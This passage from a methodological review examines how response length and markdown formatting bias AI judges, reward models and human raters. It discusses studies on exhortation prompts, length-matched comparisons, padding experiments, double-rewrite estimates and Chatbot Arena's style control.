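By these estimates, length contributed about twice as much as depth. But the estimate for word count, 0.20, doesn't control for depth or any other content, so it includes the effect of whatever longer essays tended to contain, such as a better example or an answer to an objection. The estimate for depth does control for word count, but it is imprecise, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.22.

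The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from length and how much from content, even with more precise estimates, because it never changed length without also allowing content to change. Separating the two would require more versions of the essays, such as ordinary essays with 17 words of padding, or essays written with the exhortation that an editor then trimmed by 17 words.

Two of the results suggest that the judges were responding to more than length. A translation has to reproduce a fixed source, which leaves little room for padding, but translations by exhorted models still won 61.8% of the time. This gain was smaller than the gains on other tasks, which may mean that length and elaboration help explain those larger gains, or that these models already translated about as well as they could.

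The "world-class" prompt also won without a change in word count large enough to be among the reported features. The only feature reported was rare words in essays, which rose by about seven per thousand. Zhou and Ackerman think many small improvements added up, since 66% of the 59 features they tracked moved in the direction the judges favored. The figure for the exhortation was 88%. On postmortems, only half the features moved that way, and the 55.1% win rate could be due to chance.

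Length and judged quality both fell when the prompt gave models a reason to hold back. When winning would fund something harmful, such as research on ethnically targeted bioweapons, the texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts from a prompt that offered no prize, even excluding refusals. The essays were 15 words shorter and the postmortems 25. These models seem to vary length and quality together, so the two are hard to separate in any experiment that changes only the prompt.

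### Exhortations with less consistent results

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a much less regular pattern. They put ten short messages in front of tasks from a set of 1,305, which ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion. Some offered encouragement or a $1,000 reward, others threatened a punishment or a loss of money, and two discouraged effort by calling the task futile or meaningless. The five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were older than those in Zhou and Ackerman's study.

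Discouraging messages reliably shortened answers and lowered the scores an AI judge gave them. Encouraging messages helped only some models, and where they helped, they raised the judge's rating of effort more than its rating of overall performance. The threat of losing money consistently lengthened answers.

Nahum and colleagues treat the number of tokens as a sign of effort, as psychologists sometimes do with people. This is reasonable for their purposes, but it assumes part of what we want to find out. A judge may also give a long answer a high score for effort because it is long.

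The two studies' different results may be compatible. Nahum and colleagues' judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, and a small improvement may be enough to win a direct comparison but not to change such a score. They also included many tasks on which trying harder could achieve little, while Zhou and Ackerman selected tasks on which effort makes a difference.

Making a prompt clearer, rather than more urgent, can also improve results. In *Less Back-and-Forth*, Ghosh (2026) compared raw prompts with versions improved with a checklist, using ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The improved prompts averaged 7.50 points out of 8, against 5.67 for the raw ones, and used fewer tokens on average. The study was small and didn't test exhortation, but the gain didn't depend on longer exchanges.

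More detail in the prompt doesn't always help. In *HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks, longer inputs correlated with longer outputs, but on guided and open-ended tasks, longer inputs and longer outputs both correlated with lower scores from the AI judge. These correlations compare different tasks, and the tasks with long inputs may have been harder.

### A prompt that asks for quality and detail

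In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues used their division of quality into desirability and information mass to build a better prompt. They argue that length influences a judge mainly because longer answers contain more information.

They estimate information mass from numerical representations of the instructions and the answers, using conditional entropy:

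H(answer | instruction) = H(instruction, answer) − H(instruction)

This measures roughly how much variety the answers add to the variety already in the instructions. It rises with length, from 0.51 for answers averaging 146 words to 0.63 for answers averaging 913. But the calculation doesn't account for whether the information is true or useful, so a digression can count as much as an explanation.

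To test desirability, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo produce answers that were biased, illogical, offensive or otherwise flawed, while keeping information mass almost the same as in its ordinary answers. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, and it preferred the ordinary answers. One of the losing versions used a "verbose" prompt that asked for trivia and tangential anecdotes. This is weaker evidence against length bias than it seems, because the researchers kept the verbose answers close to the ordinary ones in word count, so the trivia replaced useful content instead of adding to it.

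The copy-paste condition is closer to a test of padding. It repeated the ordinary answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information, and these answers also lost. They did much better when the judge was Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. So a judge's resistance to crude padding seems to depend on how capable it is, and even a judge that does well on this test might not detect padding in fluent new sentences.

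The researchers then wrote a "Quality Enhancement" prompt meant to raise both desirability and information mass. They told the model that it was an expert assistant and asked for a "richly detailed response that explores all its dimensions", with comprehensive coverage, relevance, logic and accuracy. Most of these instructions ask for broader scope, so any gain is weak evidence about the effect of exhortation.

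With this prompt, GPT-4 Turbo won 70.2% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. Three other models gained between 14 and 22 points against the same baseline. On five other sets of instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's gain ranged from 9 to 23 points, so the raw benefit depends a good deal on the instructions.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval with length-matched comparisons, to find out how much of the gain came from length. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer every instruction five times, asking for 0–200 words, 200–400 words and so on up to 1,000. AdapAlpaca compares each answer under test with the reference answer from the same length range, so a 520-word answer is compared with a reference of 400 to 600 words.

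Twenty-five researchers and other professionals from the tech industry also chose between the answers. The table gives the win rates for GPT-4 Turbo with three prompts. "Concise" asked for only the most crucial points, and "Detailed" asked for thorough coverage of all relevant aspects.

| Prompt | Judge: raw | Judge: length-controlled | Judge: length-matched | Humans: raw | Humans: length-matched |
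|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 55.4% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Quality Enhancement | 70.2% | 49.4% | 57.8% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

With the judge, the Quality Enhancement prompt was 20.2 points above an even split before matching and 7.8 points above after it, so 39% of the gain remained. With the human raters, the lead fell from 16.7 points to 8.9, so 53% remained. The regression removed the entire gain, leaving a length-controlled rate of 49.4%, slightly below an even split.

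Similar shares of the Detailed prompt's gain remain after matching, about a third for the judge and half for the humans. But about a quarter remains after the regression, which places Detailed above Quality Enhancement. In every other column of the table, Quality Enhancement is first.

Two other models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, followed the same order with the Quality Enhancement prompt. The raw win rate was highest, followed by the length-matched rate and then the length-controlled rate. For Llama 3 70B, these were 56.5%, 50.9% and 42.6%. The figures don't show what share of the gain survived, because calculating that also requires each model's length-matched win rate without the prompt.

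Matching answers by length sometimes leaves most of a gain in place. Hu and colleagues also compared Tülu 2 models before and after preference training, which had lengthened their answers by 39% to 45%. Between two-thirds and five-sixths of the increase in win rate remained after matching, although these models still won fewer than one in five comparisons.

### Which estimate to trust

Hu and colleagues prefer matching because it brings the judge and the human raters to within about one point of each other, while the regression's length-controlled rates differ from the human ones by 24, 7 and 17 points for the three prompts. But this is not a fair test of the regression, because those human votes were on answers of unequal length.

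It is better to compare the length-controlled rates with the human votes on length-matched pairs. By that measure, they are off by 5.6 points for Concise, 1.9 for Detailed and 9.5 for Quality Enhancement. The regression still does worse than the judge's own length-matched votes. It is reasonably close for Detailed, but its error is serious for Quality Enhancement, the prompt that had the most to gain.

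Matching has its own problem, which is that the references came from prompts too. The results for the reference answers, each set against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers of 364 words on average, show what a word count alone can do:

| Words requested | Average words written | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
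| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

A plain request for 600 to 800 words won 71.2% of comparisons, slightly more than the Quality Enhancement prompt, which asked for depth and accuracy. The raw win rates alone give no reason to think that the more elaborate prompt did anything a word count could not. This doesn't prove that the judge rewarded length itself, since a model asked for more words will usually add some useful content. The win rate fell when the prompt asked for 800 to 1,000 words, which also suggests that the judge favored longer answers only up to a point, at least when the prompt set the length.

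The references in the 200–400 row were almost exactly as long as the ordinary answers but won only 47.3% of the time. Writing to a word count may have made them slightly worse, perhaps because some questions need 50 words and others 600. If so, an ordinary answer would beat a reference of the same length about 52.7% of the time even without an ambitious prompt. Subtracting that 2.7-point advantage over an even split from the Quality Enhancement prompt's length-matched lead leaves about 5 of the original 20 points, or a quarter of the gain instead of two-fifths.

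That correction is uncertain. With 805 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a true rate of 50% could have produced the 47.3% by chance. But the handicap may be larger in the longer ranges, where the model had more space to fill. Hu and colleagues had annotators rate samples of the references for redundancy from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), and the average rose only from 1.33 in the shortest range to 1.57 in the longest. This makes heavy padding unlikely, but rating an answer on its own doesn't show whether the same model would have written a better one without the word limit.

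The ranges are also wide enough that some length bias could remain within each one. Answers of 410 and 590 words count as matched, as do answers of 20 and 190 words.

Matching answers by length may also understate how much the ambitious prompt helped. It compares a 550-word answer with another of about 550 words, which probably covers more than the ordinary 364-word answer the user would otherwise have received. If the extra coverage was useful, the ambitious prompt did help, although asking for a word count might have helped as much.

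The length-matched rate is therefore the one to trust when judging whether a prompt does more than a request for the same number of words. The Quality Enhancement prompt probably does, and this additional effect accounts for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the judge's original preference. Sampling error on the 57.8% would widen that range in both directions. The length-controlled rate of 49.4% is less believable, because human raters still preferred the Quality Enhancement prompt's answers when they compared answers of similar length.

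These shares come from a November 2023 model judging its own answers. The same references wouldn't work for newer models, because a 2026 model would beat them for reasons unrelated to the prompt. A new test would need references from the same model that answers the ambitious prompt.

### Lifting a word limit on frontier models

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on the frontier models of late 2026. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest models because of the cost. The closest test, in *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), changes only the length limit in the prompt.

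In the benchmark, a model reads ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and writes a planning brief. An AI judge then checks the brief against a list of requirements written by experts. The prompt always includes the instruction to "be thorough and specific", and the standard version adds a limit of 3,000 words.

Without the limit, GPT-6 Astra's briefs grew from 2,333 words to 7,084, and its score rose from 0.485 to 0.562, where 1 is a perfect brief. The score at 2,333 words was more than six times the gain from the next 4,751. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.370 to 0.493 as its briefs nearly tripled in length. The average gain across twenty models was 0.098. Eighteen models improved, and the other two wrote fewer than 1,800 words even without the limit.

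Some of that average gain comes from reduced truncation rather than from a change in how the models wrote. The benchmark discards everything after the 3,000th word, and many models exceeded that limit. Claude Opus 5 did so in 27 of its 30 briefs, so its rise from 0.514 to 0.699 partly reflects material it was already writing that had been cut off before judging. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded the limit, so truncation did not affect its smaller gain.

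The judge in this test checks for specific content, so the gain is evidence that longer briefs covered more of what the experts wanted. Both prompts ask for thoroughness, so the gain isn't evidence about exhortation. It also doesn't show whether a commander would rather read 7,000 words than 2,300.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also varied how much five models reasoned before writing, with the word limit in place. Reasoning effort is a setting, not a prompt, but varying it helps show whether more thought improves an answer without lengthening it. Between low and high effort, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning grew from 24 tokens to 3,533, while its briefs grew by only 5% and its score rose only from 0.459 to 0.467. Claude Sonnet 5's score improved the most, from 0.338 to 0.417, but its briefs also became 47% longer.

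## Experiments that lengthen an answer without improving it

A researcher can measure length bias more directly by keeping the prompt fixed, lengthening the finished answer without adding anything useful, and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. If the added text is indeed useless, the researcher can attribute any change to length bias without running a regression.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, write the verdict as a function of three things:

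verdict = f(Q, Z, C)

Q is how well each answer does the task. Z covers attributes that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as verbosity or tone, and C is the surrounding context, such as a claim that most people prefer one of the answers. A judge is biased if changing Z or C changes the verdict while Q stays the same.

Suppose one answer correctly says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and a longer one says that "after detailed examination of the decimal values" 0.11 is greater. A judge that picks the longer answer may be biased toward length, or may not understand decimals. To separate bias from error, Zhou and colleagues count only the pairs that a judge got right before the edit. They tested 11 AI judges and seven reward models for 12 kinds of bias, including length, and found that some judges were substantially more susceptible than others.

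### Lengthening the worse answer

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, gave six AI judges 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a fairly good answer and a worse one to each question, then lengthened the worse one under instructions to add no new information. A judge without length bias should give the same verdict before and after the change. Since verdicts sometimes change when a judge sees the same pair again, the researchers also repeated the original comparison unedited.

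| Judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Same verdict after lengthening | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 97.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9% | 95.2% | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.0% | 91.5% | 7.5 |
| GLM-4 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 8.3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 99.8% | 90.0% | 9.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 99.4% | 88.4% | 11.0 |

These differences are small, but one answer in each pair was clearly better, so a mild bias would rarely reverse the verdict. A model's answers to a bare prompt and an ambitious one are usually much closer in quality, so the same bias could decide many more of those comparisons.

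The measure also doesn't distinguish between a judge who switches to the longer answer and one who switches away from it. Ye and colleagues report that as the added length grew, some judges turned against the longer answers while others liked them more.

### Five judges, two kinds of pair

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured several biases with 375 pairs of answers, 75 of which concern length. In 50 "expansion" pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer and then a longer version that was meant to add no new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. The right verdict is a tie. The length score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. If the judge never declared a tie, a score of +0.44 would mean that it preferred the longer answer in 72% of pairs.

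The other 25 are "truncation" pairs, which compare a full answer of about 485 words with the same answer cut to about 182. In these pairs, the longer answer is better. A judge who favors length will also pass this test, so it is meant to identify judges who can't recognize a complete answer or who prefer short answers regardless of what they leave out.

Soumik also tested style, with pairs that gave the same content once in markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and once in plain prose. A positive style score means the judge prefers markdown.

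| Judge | Length score | Picks the complete answer | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

With only 50 pairs, a length score has a margin of error of up to about ±0.28. Llama and Gemini Pro clearly favored the longer answers, and Gemini Flash probably did. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but its score of −0.12 could easily be chance. It is safer to say that Claude and GPT-4o, as good judges should, showed no preference for padding and almost always recognized the complete answer when the extra length mattered.

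The expansion pairs also don't cleanly isolate the effect of added length. In 16 of the 50, the expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in nearly a third of the test, preferring the longer answer meant preferring the original. An expansion that follows the instruction to add detail without new facts can also explain the answer more clearly, which some readers would value.

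Style affected four of the five judges more than length did. Soumik says this was true of all five, but Llama's length score is slightly higher than its style score. To check whether markdown simply made the answers easier to read, Soumik and one other person compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while Gemini Pro chose it 97% of the time and Claude 83%. Two people are too few to establish what readers want, but the 40-point gap between them and Gemini Pro is unlikely to be noise.

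Claude's preference for markdown depended on the subject. It chose the markdown version every time for mathematics and factual questions but showed no preference in creative writing. A model that tries to be thorough on an ambitious prompt often adds headings and bullet points as well as words, so a researcher who corrects only for length will not remove the advantage that formatting gives.

### When a padded correct answer loses to a wrong one

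A solution to a math problem can get longer without becoming more or less correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used this to test five reward models on grade-school word problems. For each problem, they took a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length from Llama 3.1 8B, then told the same model to rewrite the correct one at two to three times the length while keeping the answer. The correct solutions grew from an average of 171 words to 477, while the incorrect ones stayed at 184.

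The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column gives that share after a repair to the models.

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | Verbose, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
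| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa is the worst judge of the five, even though it has the highest figure in the verbose column. When the two solutions were about equally long, it did no better than chance. It picked the correct one 83.7% of the time only after the correct one had become much longer. If the incorrect solutions had been padded instead, it would presumably have picked those.

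The four newer models did the opposite. They were fairly good at finding the correct solution when it was concise, and padding lowered their scores by 7.5 to 25 points. Their developers trained them on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such training can overcorrect.

It's reasonable to prefer the more concise of two correct solutions, since few readers want 477 words on a grade-school problem. But the penalty was large enough to put a wrong answer ahead of a right one. Some of the penalty may have been fair, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model and its rewrites may have muddled the working even where they kept the final answer.

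The repair works inside the reward model. Before giving a score, the model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, *h*. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for the verbose solutions and for the concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, as a "verbosity" direction *p*. They then removed that component from every answer before scoring it:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

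This restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the newer models and did little for the fourth. DeBERTa's accuracy fell back to roughly chance, which suggests that it had relied almost entirely on length. Average accuracy across the five models on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Skywork-Llama-8B's scores rise with length on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27, although padding lowered its scores for correct solutions in the mathematics test. The two results are compatible if longer answers on the general benchmark tend to contain more that deserves a reward. But a regression on the benchmark data would produce a positive length coefficient for a model that penalizes padding, at least in mathematics. Differences in content also confound length-controlled win rates, and here they could lead a researcher to get both the sign and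 the size of the length effect wrong.

### Why pure padding is hard to write

All of these experiments use a language model to lengthen answers, and models seldom change only the length. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a terse calculation became a chatty one that begins "First, let's look at the top numbers, ya know?" A judge who marks it down may be objecting to the tone rather than the length. Five people with expertise in language processing checked the lengthened answers and found that about 93% had picked up no other bias, so changes like this may still have affected some judgments.

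Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a way to cancel such side effects, which is to rewrite twice. The researcher asks a model to lengthen an answer, then asks it to shorten the result again, and compares the two rewrites with each other:

effect of length = R(long rewrite) − R(short rewrite of the long rewrite)

where R is the reward model's score. The original drops out of the comparison. If the rewriting model always corrects typos, for example, both versions have correct spelling and the difference no longer includes it.

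Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by estimating how starting with a vowel affects a review's score, an effect that should be zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. Comparing the originals with single rewrites made an opening vowel appear to lower the score, because the rewrites had fixed the typos. With double rewrites, the estimated effect was close to zero.

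They then applied the method to several leading reward models. Length affected scores much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers would suggest, and they conclude that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of such comparisons.

That conclusion assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and so cancel, which is doubtful for length in particular. A model that lengthens an answer tends to add examples and qualifications, and it tends to remove them when it shortens the answer again. The long rewrite then still contains more content than the short one, so the estimate mixes the effect of length with the effect of the added content.

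*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites, but in its own example the longer answer also adds information. The short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one is wordier, but it also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. Some readers would find the advice useful.

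They partly got around the difficulty by asking people to judge the same pairs. The longer answer won a majority of the human votes in 33.7% of pairs, but four reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time on average. The reward models therefore gave more weight to whatever the rewrites added than the human raters did. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also disagreed with the human votes, and length was one of the two features on which they disagreed most.

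The human votes are noisy, however. Three people judged each pair, and the reported agreement rate implies that they were unanimous on only about one in six usable pairs. The overall preference for shorter answers is too large to be due to chance, but the majority verdict on any single pair is unreliable.

This may explain an odd result from the same study. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on extra pairs of answers in which the padded one always lost. The models' preference for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, much closer to the human figure. Yet their disagreement with the human verdicts on individual pairs fell by less than four points, within the margin of error. Either the retraining made the models favor shorter answers in general without teaching them which long answers people dislike, or it did teach them this and the votes were too noisy to show it.

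### Instructions to the judge

Most people who use an AI judge can't retrain it or edit its internal representations, but they can change its instructions. Soumik compared nine strategies for reducing bias. The most successful was a combined prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and for scores on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie.

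| Judge | Length score: minimal prompt | Length score: step by step | Length score: combined | Agreement with people: minimal | Agreement with people: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |
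| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |

The agreement figures come from 400 comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of questions with human verdicts. The combined prompt made Claude and Gemini Flash clearly better at predicting those verdicts, but it raised the length score of four of the five judges. No strategy lowered that score for all five.

One possible reason is that the criteria include completeness and depth of reasoning, and a judge looking for them may find them in an expanded answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning alone had a similar effect on Claude and GPT-4o. Perhaps a judge who has to write out an analysis finds more to say in favor of the answer that contains more.

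The two halves of the table are consistent. The answers in MT-Bench differ in accuracy, relevance and much else, so a judge can get better at catching mistakes while also favoring filler more. High agreement with people therefore doesn't show that a judge prompt handles length well. Step-by-step reasoning did help with style, reducing Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60.

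None of the nine strategies was simply an instruction to ignore length, which many researchers would try first. Ye and colleagues recommend adding "protective phrases" to the judge's prompt but did not measure whether they reduce length bias. They found that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 could identify verbosity bias in 90% and 100% of cases when asked to look for it, but this does not show that the models would discount padding when judging answers.

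Those who can train a judge have another way to reduce bias. Zhou and colleagues trained AI judges and reward models on pairs of answers in which the rejected one had an added bias, such as extra length. They report that this reduced bias with little loss of general accuracy.

### How much depends on the judge

Length bias varies widely between judges, even in its direction. The gap of 0.56 between Llama and Claude in Soumik's test is too wide to be sampling error, and in the mathematics test one reward model rewarded padding while four penalized it. A raw win rate for an ambitious prompt could therefore be too high with one judge and too low with another.

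But knowing which model is the judge isn't enough to predict the bias. GPT-4o was least biased by length in the test by Ye and colleagues, and it was neutral in Soumik's test with a minimal prompt. Under the combined prompt, its length score rose by 0.32, more than the original gap between GPT-4o and Gemini Flash. Any measurement of length bias therefore applies to a particular judge with particular instructions and, probably, a particular kind of padding.

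These judges are also all at least a generation behind the frontier models of late 2026, and results from reward models show that the bias can reverse as developers try to remove it. Someone comparing prompts today would do better to test their own judge on a few hundred padded pairs, with the instructions they plan to use, than to rely on a published figure.

Such a check would also help interpret results from prompt experiments. In Soumik's test, nearly tripling an answer's length moved even the most susceptible judge only to about a 72–28 split, assuming few ties. Zhou and Ackerman used different judges and tasks, but Soumik's result adds to the doubt that a few extra words could explain the larger margin for their exhorted essays.

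### Between padding and useful content

A more basic limitation of padding experiments is that ambitious prompts seldom produce pure padding. A model told to go beyond the basics adds another example, a section on risks or a fifteenth chart. Most of this is material that some readers would want and others would skip. Soumik's two kinds of pair test the extremes, where the extra text is worthless or plainly needed. A judge could pass both tests and still give too much credit for additions that fall between them.

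Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to this middle ground when they tested vagueness. They rewrote answers to research questions to touch on many aspects of the subject without explaining any, and compared these with answers of roughly the same length that explained one point in depth. The reward models scored the broad, shallow version higher about 61% of the time. On more than half of the pairs, their choices differed from the majority choice of three expert raters, who also coauthored the study.

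A request for a comprehensive answer can easily produce that kind of breadth. Matching the answers by length would not remove the advantage, because the two versions were already about equally long. A padding test would not detect it either, because the broad version does mention more things. An experiment to measure how much a judge overvalues such material needs pairs of answers in which the additions are real but of limited use, and someone other than the judge has to decide how useful they are to the reader.

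## How human raters respond to longer answers

Researchers usually check an AI judge by comparing its choices with those of human raters. If the raters also overvalue length, a judge can agree with them closely and still reward padding.

People often choose the longer of two answers, but that alone isn't length bias, because longer answers often contain more information. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model make answers wordier, people preferred the longer version in only about a third of pairs. Raters may therefore like long answers in general and still dislike extra words. Most of the evidence on human raters is about their general preference for longer answers.

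### Preference data and the models trained on it

Hu and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, examined 14 widely used preference datasets, which are collections of paired answers with one marked as better. The chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. Hu and colleagues think length bias in language models starts with such data, because reward models learn the bias from it and pass it on in training.

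Training on a reward model's scores can turn a mild preference into a strong tendency. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices gives the longer answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The raters still preferred the shorter answer in four pairs out of ten, but the reward model now gives the longer one a higher score every time. Training on those scores pushes a model to lengthen all of its answers, not six in ten. (Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its starting point, which slows the drift but doesn't reverse it.)

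Hu and colleagues also used ten common reward models to score GPT-4 Turbo's concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. The detailed answers' average lead over the ordinary ones ranged from 0.31 to 1.96 points across the models. Under the standard formula for converting score differences into preference probabilities, leads of that size correspond to a 58% to 88% chance of being preferred.

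However, the detailed answers came from a prompt that asked for thorough coverage, so the reward models may have been rewarding content. The datasets have the same problem, because if better answers tended to be longer, raters who ignored length would still choose longer answers on average. Hu and colleagues themselves call it an oversimplification to attribute human preference to length alone.

In one example, the task is to decide whether a tweet is offensive. The AI judge preferred a redundant answer of more than 500 words, while the human raters preferred a much shorter one. Overall, though, those raters preferred ordinary answers to concise ones even more often than the judge did.

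### Where people and AI judges disagree

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human choices between answers to questions that need several sentences of explanation. They had three AI judges choose between the answers in a test sample, then counted the disagreements by length.

| AI judge | People chose the shorter answer, judge the longer | People chose the longer answer, judge the shorter | Difference |
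|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 248 | 184 | 64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 232 | 199 | 33 |

Only disagreements can make a judge choose the longer answer more often than people do, so the last column shows how many more times it did. GPT-4o agreed with people 69.4% of the time, which implies a sample of about 1,370 pairs. On a sample of that size, it chose the longer answer about 5.6 percentage points more often than people did. The differences for GPT-4o and Gemini are too large to be due to chance, but Llama's could be due to chance.

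In Jahan and colleagues' counts, GPT-4o and Gemini chose the longer answer more often than people did. The paper describes the models as biased toward long answers, but noise in the human choices could also produce such a gap. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and people identify the better answer three-quarters of the time. They will choose the longer answer in 55% of pairs (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). A perfect judge would choose it in 60%, and would look biased by five percentage points compared with people.

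The human choices here are probably noisy. About 70% of the sample comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the "preferred" answer is the one that was posted later but scored higher. Many voters may never have compared the two.

Jahan and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the human choice from nine qualities of the answers nearly as well as the best AI judge does. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41) and conciseness (0.17). Conciseness here is based on the density of content words, so a long answer can be concise. Good raters should favor answers that cover more and waste fewer words.

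The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because language models scored the answers for completeness and coherence. If those models gave higher scores to longer answers, a human preference for length would appear in the formula as a preference for completeness. Factual accuracy had a weight of only 0.05, perhaps because readers of an explanation often can't check it.

### Essay grades

Teachers and examiners were scoring open-ended writing long before anyone rated chatbots. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared human and AI scores on three large sets of student essays. The table gives the correlation between score and word count, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

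| Essays | What graders scored | Human scores | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (US students in grades 6–10) | Overall quality | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS (learners of English as a foreign language) | Content, organization, language | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE (English language learners) | Cohesion and five aspects of language | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Human graders scored ASAP essays that were 100 words longer about half a point higher, on a scale of one to six. The model's scores depended less on length. Kucia and colleagues conclude that the model followed the content criteria more closely and avoided a human tendency to confuse length with quality.

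The correlations don't establish that. A 13-year-old who can develop an argument and answer an objection will usually write more than one who can't, so a fair grade should rise with length. The model's scores may also track length less closely because they are less accurate. Random errors in scores weaken their correlation with everything, including length. The model's agreement with the human graders on these essays was only moderate to good (a weighted kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement).

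On the ELLIPSE essays, the model's scores tracked length nearly twice as closely as people's scores did. Five of the six scores were for features such as grammar and vocabulary, which a grader can assess without rewarding length. So this model's scores aren't consistently more or less tied to length than people's are.

The correlations between length and human graders' scores range from 0.18 to 0.71, possibly because length matters more to graders when they give a single overall score than when they score separate features. The students and assignments differed too. A vote between two chatbot answers is also a single overall judgment.

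These results complicate the use of human scores as the standard. On the ASAP essays, a developer might get the AI grader to agree more closely with people by making it more sensitive to word count. Whether that improved the grader would depend on why the human scores track length.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, which then ran the public voting site Chatbot Arena, introduced "style control" in August 2024 after users asked why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

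The ordinary ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry regression, which gives each model a strength, β, and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds four features of the answers, each with its own coefficient, γ:

P(A wins) = logistic( β_A − β_B + γ₁ · length + γ₂ · lists + γ₃ · headers + γ₄ · bold )

Length is measured in tokens, and the other three terms count markdown elements. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, (A − B)/(A + B), which LMSYS then normalizes. An extra 20 tokens therefore matters much more when the answers are 40 and 20 tokens long than when they are 520 and 500. The regression in AlpacaEval treats those two gaps as equal.

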